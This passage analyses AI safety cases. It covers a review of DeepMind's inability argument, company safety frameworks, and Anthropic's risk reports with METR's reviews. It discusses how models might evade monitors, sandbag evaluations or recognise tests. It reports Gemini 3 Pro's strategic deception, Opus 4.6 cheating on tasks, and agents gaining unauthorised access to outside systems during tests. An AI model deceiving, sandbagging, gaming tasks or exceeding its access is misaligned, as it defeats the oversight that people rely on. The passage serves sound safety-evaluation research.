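If any of the three claims is false, evidence about employees does not show how much stealth a model needs. Each claim also needs a different kind of support. Historians of accidents and fraud could test the claim about the past. DeepMind could make the claim about how closely companies watch AI true for its own offices by specifying the oversight and enforcing it. The reviewers similarly suggest that DeepMind could limit the safety case to an environment with particular oversight mechanisms.

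The similarity between AI and humans is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because AI can operate at a much larger scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's checks miss one harmful change in 10,000. An employee who makes ten attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least one past the checks. If many copies of a model make 10,000 attempts between them, the chance is about 63%. The 63% figure exaggerates the danger, because the checks would catch nearly all the attempts and people would presumably respond long before the last one. Still, oversight that is adequate for employees may not be enough for AI.

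DeepMind also left "default oversight" undefined. The reviewers could not tell who would check the model's work, who could block an action, how quickly anyone could intervene or how the model would be shut down. Without those details, nobody can compare the oversight of models with the oversight of employees.

### Two accidents as counterexamples

Barrett and colleagues offer two main counterexamples to the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases the damage came from access to an important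 system and a failure of ordinary controls, and it required no exceptional stealth.

Whether these cases count depends on what "severe harm" means. DeepMind's safety case doesn't define it, so the reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample by that standard, but Knight Capital's loss is not, because it was less than half of the $1 billion threshold. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The CrowdStrike outage might not meet that description.

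DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents. Its paragraph about oversight concerns people who try to sabotage their company, and an accident does not show that a saboteur would have succeeded. This is a good reply if the safety case is only about scheming. But accidents do count against the top claim in the diagram, which says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" and does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded this claim broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

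They also provide some evidence about sabotage. Controls that miss an honest mistake would probably miss the same change made deliberately, and catching the saboteur afterwards would not undo the harm. But one disaster among a vast number of routine updates shows only that controls sometimes fail, not how likely a particular saboteur is to succeed.

The reviewers mention a better counterexample only in passing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion, well above $1 billion, on unauthorised trades that a trader had deliberately hidden from the people whose job was to check them. DeepMind might answer that he was unusually skilled at concealment. The reviewers say the case did not involve top human-level covert behaviour, but they give no argument for this.

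Together, the examples refute the claim that a model without exceptional stealth cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could instead claim that ordinary oversight usually prevents severe harm, which is much more plausible. But that would show only that such a model would usually fail to cause severe harm, and DeepMind would need to estimate how often.

### Other premises without enough support

DeepMind's claim that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm has a similar weakness. DeepMind described the evidence as expert consensus, citing work by Ajeya Cotra and by Richard Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers agree that Cotra's report supports the need for some awareness in deliberate scheming, but the report doesn't specify how much. Ngo and colleagues also discuss ways AI can go wrong without situational awareness, such as by exploiting flaws in its training reward. The sources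 therefore don't establish "basic" awareness as the minimum for severe harm.

The terms "basic situational awareness" and "top human-level stealth" also lack precise definitions. DeepMind could not show that its tests covered all of a capability without first defining what that capability included.

The argument also lacks side-claims to justify its steps. An obvious one would be that severe harm cannot occur by a route that bypasses both capabilities, which serves the same purpose as the claim that a hazard list is complete. The reviewers tested this claim by looking for such routes, and found several that begin with human error. For example, an employee might give a model far more access than its task requires, or approve a faulty change that the model proposed. The model could then cause serious damage without hiding anything or knowing much about its situation. The top claim, as DeepMind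 worded it, covers these routes even though they fall outside a case about scheming.

Another objection to the "OR" is that a model with stealth but no situational awareness might still cause harm if people gave it the information it would otherwise have to discover. Showing that the model lacks awareness would then not be enough, so the reviewers recommend arguing that it lacks both capabilities. DeepMind tested for both, so it could try to argue this from its existing evidence, but with less confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests justify 80% confidence that the model lacks stealth and 80% that it lacks awareness. If the two are independent, confidence that it lacks at least one is 96%, and confidence that it lacks both is 64%.

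The tests may not be independent. A model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If there were a 10% chance of this, and it would invalidate all the results, the tests could not justify more than 90% confidence in either version. According to the reviewers, DeepMind acknowledged the possibility but took no measures against it. The reviewers consider the reasoning circular, because a model that could sandbag would already have some of the awareness that the tests are supposed to rule out.

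The reviewers also question whether DeepMind tested the right thing. In use, a model may have tools, a memory, access to company systems and software that guides it through long tasks. Their diagram of such a system has eleven components, and they found that DeepMind's tests mainly examined one, the language model itself. Some of the others could supply awareness that the model lacks on its own. For instance, a memory would let it gather facts over many sessions, whereas most of the awareness tests last only one.

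DeepMind sensibly limited the case to the tested models and their immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers wanted measurable conditions for when the case would expire. DeepMind was also working to improve some of the capabilities whose absence made the model safe, because planning and awareness of context make a model more useful.

### How much the tests confirm

The eleven awareness tests provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of them have the same basic design as Max Tokens, in which the model must realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one requires the model to repair a broken tool and the other to find information in a log, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could fail all nine similar tests for a single reason, such as giving up too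 easily, and still be aware of its situation in other ways.

The two most informative stealth tests measure covering up an action and evading a monitor, because a very stealthy model should do well on both. Poor results in Strategic Rule Breaking might mean only that a model plans badly. The test of influencing decisions measures persuasion more than stealth, so its high success rate is not clear evidence of stealth.

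The reviewers judged how strongly the results confirmed each claim.

| Claim | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
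| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

In each branch, the evidence is stronger for what happened in the tests than for what the model could do in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this gap between what evidence measures and the useful conclusion drawn from it. DeepMind also tested few people for its comparison with humans, and their results varied widely. It advised readers to take these results "with a pinch of salt".

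To reach these judgements, two reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They had considered calculating the confirmation measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but did not publish figures because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the outputs of the exercise "not directly useful", but still recommend it to reviewers who have time because it made them examine the evidence carefully. This fits the earlier criticism of numerical methods, since the benefit came from thinking about the evidence and not from the scores.

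### Twenty defeaters, half of them already stated

The reviewers' detailed list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which they mark as already noted by DeepMind. The table groups all 20 by the part of the argument each one challenges.

| Part of the argument | Already noted by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the top claim | 0 | 1 |
| Harm requires both capabilities together | 0 | 3 |
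| Harm requires situational awareness | 0 | 2 |
| Harm requires top human-level stealth | 5 | 1 |
| The model lacks that stealth | 3 | 1 |
| The model lacks that awareness | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The totals are only a rough measure of who found which defeaters. Sandbagging appears twice, once for each set of tests. One defeater credited to the reviewers is that DeepMind chose the pass mark for the awareness tests arbitrarily, but DeepMind had itself described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

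DeepMind looked critically at its tests and at the comparison between AI and employees. It listed no defeaters for the wording of its top claim, the need for situational awareness, or the idea that harm requires both capabilities together. Six of the reviewers' ten additions concern those parts. DeepMind had designed the tests around the two capabilities, so its researchers may have found it harder to question whether these were the right ones to test.

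All five defeaters that DeepMind listed under the need for stealth concern the comparison with employees. DeepMind had therefore written down most of the reasons to doubt two of the three premises that the reviewers later extracted. It called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable.

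Stating these weaknesses openly was useful. The reviewers used several of them in their own argument against relying on oversight, and any reader can do the same. BAE Systems, by contrast, gave its customer the impression that the Nimrod work was finished. But stating a weakness does not reduce its effect on the conclusion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that companies will watch AI less closely than they watch employees, and that this would defeat the argument. DeepMind could not justify describing a model as "almost certainly" incapable of severe harm, however clearly it had stated the problem.

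Under Assurance 2.0, these open defeaters leave the top claim unsupported. One defeater the reviewers added is that DeepMind gave no evidence for its assumption that oversight works. They suggest that DeepMind show how well people and monitoring software perform in realistic conditions, including when a model is trying to evade them. DeepMind could, for example, plant harmful changes in a model's work and count how many the checks catch. It could then use this measurement instead of the comparison with employees.

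### What the structured method added

Barrett and colleagues credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find important problems, but their account makes it hard to tell how much it helped. They report that many of the concerns they later developed were already evident when the six reviewers first read the case, before the structured analysis began. More experienced reviewers noticed more. The team had studied the method the week before, so it may have influenced what they noticed, but no second team reviewed the case without it for comparison. Bloomfield also has an interest in the method's success.

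The structured work probably helped most with the oversight premise. A reader might sense that comparing models with employees is risky, but going through the argument claim by claim led the reviewers to check what the label "threat modelling and examples" referred to, then write out what else the comparison required. This produced specific claims that DeepMind could support or abandon.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, arguing that DeepMind relied too heavily on test results, relied on human oversight without justification, and examined the model but not the company's processes, such as how it controls later changes to the model. These are narrower than a full counter-case, because the reviewers try to show only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm will happen.

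Some of this criticism would apply to almost any AI safety case. For example, the reviewers say that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of about one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that nobody can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside. If that is the standard, DeepMind's argument would have failed even with better tests. This matters to a regulator deciding whether to accept test-based cases at all, but it is less useful to DeepMind for improving this one. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

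### Research paper or reason to release a model

The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they could not establish that it had. DeepMind cited the case in its model card, a summary of the model's safety, when reporting that the model had not reached a level that would trigger an alert. But in its safety framework of September 2025, the company described its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory.

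Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had launched in late March without a model card. The safety case was published in May, so the paper was probably not the basis for the release, although DeepMind could have run the tests before the launch.

If the case was only research, several criticisms would matter less, since nobody would expect a research paper to include a hazard log, numerical targets for reducing risk or a full description of the company's oversight. The objections to the premises would remain, because a method with a doubtful premise can mislead anyone who uses it later.

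Google later used the inability argument to explain why a worrying result about a released model was tolerable. Outside testers found in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness, so the deception was "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm". It cited the 2025 paper for the claim that severe harm requires both capabilities. This explanation depends on the premise about human oversight, although Google called the approach exploratory and did not tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

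DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Ten days before the review's date, however, it had released a new version of its safety framework that relates to some of the same questions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made stealth and situational awareness a formal threshold. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may consider the model's tendencies and the defences around it. This would give Google a reason to examine oversight directly. The framework also defines internal deployment as use by Google employees, which suggests a wider group than DeepMind's own staff. The reviewers could not tell which group the safety case referred to.

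Under the framework, a model below all of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. For misalignment, that rule still depends on DeepMind having identified the right capabilities. The framework's definition of a safety case cites the 2025 paper.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a later paper, describes tests of whether models scheme when given realistic opportunities. Evidence that a model rarely tries to scheme would support a different argument from evidence that it can't, and could remain useful after models can pass DeepMind's tests of scheming ability. That argument would need to assume that models behave in the tests as they do elsewhere, but models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

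## AI companies' frameworks and risk reports: which assumptions are stated and which are supported

DeepMind set out the premises of its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a diagram, which is unusual. AI companies mostly write about safety in safety frameworks and risk reports. A safety framework is a policy on how the company will find and control catastrophic risks from its models. In a risk report, the company argues that the risk from particular models is acceptable. In most frameworks, companies barely acknowledge the assumptions behind their safety measures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states many more assumptions in its risk reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has found several of these poorly supported, even where it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

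### Assumptions in safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion concerns assurance processes, the paper's term for measures that give positive evidence that a model won't cause harm even though it has dangerous capabilities. To score well, a company must state the key technical assumptions behind these measures. It might assume, for example, that no model has deliberately done badly in a test without anyone noticing, or that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer. The company must also justify these assumptions by testing them and reporting how confident it is in the results.

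| Score | Companies | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 25% | Meta | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Barely acknowledged |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | Not mentioned |

Google DeepMind scored highest because it explicitly recognises in its framework that such measures depend on assumptions, for instance about what a model tends to do, though it does not set out the assumptions behind each measure. Meta acknowledged the issue indirectly, by noting that deception could make test results unreliable. A company could therefore earn one of the two highest scores just by admitting that it was making assumptions.

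This criterion has little effect on the overall ranking because it is worth only 0.75% of the total. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, despite scoring 10% here, while Google DeepMind came fifth with 20%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately scored only the frameworks, so a company can score 10% and still discuss its assumptions at length in other documents, as Anthropic does. Whether the assumptions are in the framework matters because a framework is a commitment made in advance. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but this power does not cover conditions the framework never mentions. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write G42's framework. The scores do not reflect the new policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

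Another gap in the frameworks resembles an incomplete hazard list. Most companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None scored above 10% for having a process to discover unlisted kinds of risk before release. Few explain what they leave out, though Cohere says it excludes the risk that AI systems will act autonomously or copy themselves because research on the subject is immature. That is close to arguing from ignorance, because immature research leaves the size of a risk unknown.

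### The European code of practice

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report must explain why those risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report.

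Suppose a developer argues that its test results are reliable because the model can't tell a test from real use. Under the code, the developer would have to state that the argument fails if the model learns to recognise tests, and the AI Office could ask how the developer would find out. This requirement resembles Leveson's leading indicators and has the same limit, since the developer can list only the assumptions it has noticed. A condition it describes as a future possibility may also already be true.

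### Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published its first report on sabotage in 2025 as a pilot, partly to find gaps in its safety strategy before its policy required a full argument. The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* from early 2026 reached the same conclusion about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

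Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model undermining safety research or distorting decisions in a major government. It then made four general claims to show that sabotage of any kind was unlikely. The table summarises the support for each claim and the verdict in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

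| Anthropic's claim | Main support | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are unlikely to give a model dangerous, consistent goals that Anthropic did not intend | Experience with earlier models, and a check of what training rewarded | Agreed, but thought Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model to offer strong reassurance |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring and outside tests | Agreed |
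| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | The model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and the realism of the tests | Uncertain |
| The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Tests, and a survey of 16 staff | Agreed, but found significant problems with the reasoning |

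The second claim has the most direct evidence, but it is only about what the assessment found, so it would be true even if the model had dangerous goals that the assessment missed. Anthropic needs the third claim to conclude that the model probably has no such goals. That claim rests much more on judgement, and it was the only one of the four that METR would not endorse.

The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the assessment there is a 5% chance that the model has dangerous goals. If the assessment would detect such goals nine times out of ten, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 0.5%. If the model can hide its goals well enough that the assessment would detect them only two times out of ten, finding nothing reduces the chance only to about 4%.

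METR expected models to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and thought Anthropic had not studied deeply enough how this affected their behaviour. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. Its examples of misbehaviour include 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the conditions were not identical.

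The fourth claim relied partly on staff opinion. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff in its survey believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally called this likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. If Anthropic questioned only those five, it could have caught people who overrated the model but not people who underrated it. Leveson's account of confirmation bias would predict such a mistake.

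The survey was Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do by itself. METR recommended replacing the survey with tests that could rule out dangerous abilities, and believed it was still possible to design such tests.

### The list of pathways

Anthropic's argument also depended on its list of eight pathways being complete, as a hazard list must be. METR agreed that low risk on each pathway indicated low risk overall, and rated the support for this step sufficient. METR's review explains its disagreements but not its agreements, so readers can't tell what persuaded METR.

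METR did find one unstated premise. One of the pathways is sabotage of research at other large AI developers. Anthropic's reasons for thinking this unlikely would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude on a large scale with less thorough safeguards. The 2025 pilot had listed the absence of such a customer as one of the claims its conclusion depended on. The Opus 4.6 report had a similar list, for judging whether its conclusion would apply to later models, but it left this claim out even though the argument still needed it.

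### Evidence that only the reviewers saw

Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR and showed it five passages that the public version omits. Some of the answers led METR to withdraw objections. METR dropped one objection after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. That explanation is not in either document, so outsiders can't judge it.

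Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the result but made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

This kind of review depends on the company's honesty. After the 2025 pilot, METR said it had needed to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR reported that it had reworded one minor point at Anthropic's request, without affecting its main conclusions.

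METR was also more confident in the overall conclusion because, by March, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Like the Nimrod's long service, this is weak evidence about rare disasters. It is even weaker evidence about sabotage as Anthropic defines it, because the catastrophe could come long after the model's actions. It also came too late to inform the decision whether to release the model.

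### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its evidence

METR (2026) was more critical of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate.

The evidence again included a staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also covered only full automation. It left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of the work, which might also be dangerous. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks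 from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, repeated the objections about the survey and partial automation.

In this case the conclusion held up better than the argument for it. But a company that reused the argument for a more capable model could not count on the conclusion holding up again, because the survey could produce the same result whether or not the new model was dangerous.

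Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April 2026. Three days later Anthropic made a small change of wording to clarify that the people who tested its monitoring system by trying to defeat it had attacked only one key component. A reader who relied on that test as evidence for the whole system would have to assume that the other components worked too.

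### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states more of its premises. Its argument about misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend, has eight main claims. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", makes the completeness of Anthropic's list of dangers a separate claim, much as Assurance 2.0 would require. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models might be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

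The third claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It rests on four subclaims, two that such misalignment is unlikely and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent. But one subclaim relies on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, and another on its assessment of the current ones. If both generations of models could recognise the tests, the two pieces of evidence would have the same flaw.

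Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question the reasoning but not check the data behind it.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to start worrying about this risk.

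Outsiders can't easily settle that disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. More access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but the public must still take that judgement largely on trust.

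### When isolation failed

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president discussed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Any safety argument that assumed the agents could not reach real systems outside the test would have had a false premise.

Anthropic also relied on some test environments being isolated from the internet when they were not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

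Anthropic's search for such incidents also relied on a false assumption. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But the scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in that set.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but Anthropic still has to assume that Claude would detect a different kind of incident involving another Claude model.

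### Arguing from tests at release

All these incidents happened during testing, which a safety case about releasing a model to the public might not cover. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on release. They think AI safety researchers borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation but left out much of the method. Habli is one of the York researchers who had earlier described the evidence for safety cases in general as poor.

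Feakins and colleagues criticise arguments that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. They want AI developers to work more like aircraft engineers, who identify hazards and decide how to reduce them throughout development. In aircraft engineering, tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, are only one part of the safety argument. An AI developer could, for example, change its training methods to limit what a model can contribute to biological or chemical weapons. Before building a new kind of model, managers could consider whether its reasoning would be harder for people to read. The safety case would record these decisions, and the developer would keep it up to date until retiring the model.

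An argument from clean test results needs a premise like Anthropic's third claim about Opus 4.6, according to Greenwell and colleagues' test for arguments from ignorance. Hazard analysis during development would add a different kind of evidence and could suggest tests that nobody had considered. If an engineer had considered the risk of someone connecting a test environment to the internet by mistake, somebody might have checked the connection before the tests began.

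Feakins and colleagues also dispute other researchers' suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable AI systems. They think a more capable system may depend even more on the organisation that runs it. The Nimrod inquiry's findings about carelessness support this view.

There are still good reasons to focus on release. It is a definite decision about a finished model, and outsiders can repeat tests on that model. Claims about development are harder to verify. METR, for example, needed private correspondence to learn how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 report influenced much of the work on AI safety cases, deliberately focused on release but noted that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training.

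A model's behaviour is also hard to predict from its training. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a thicker beam will carry, but nobody can reliably use a description of a language model's training to work out which goals the model will acquire. Tests will therefore have to provide much of the evidence, even if the safety case begins early. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI needs new techniques, but don't think this is a reason to abandon the older ones.

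Their criticism applies less to Anthropic's recent reports than to the research they surveyed. Anthropic's August report covers some unreleased models and describes a review before staff start using a model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic scanned the tasks it had used in training for signs that they rewarded power-seeking. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, so people did a basic check of those.

This is much less than the hazard analysis that Feakins and colleagues want, but it gives reviewers something to question besides the final tests. In its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR objected that Anthropic's main argument treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the main source of dangerous goals, when such goals might also come from other stages of training. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.
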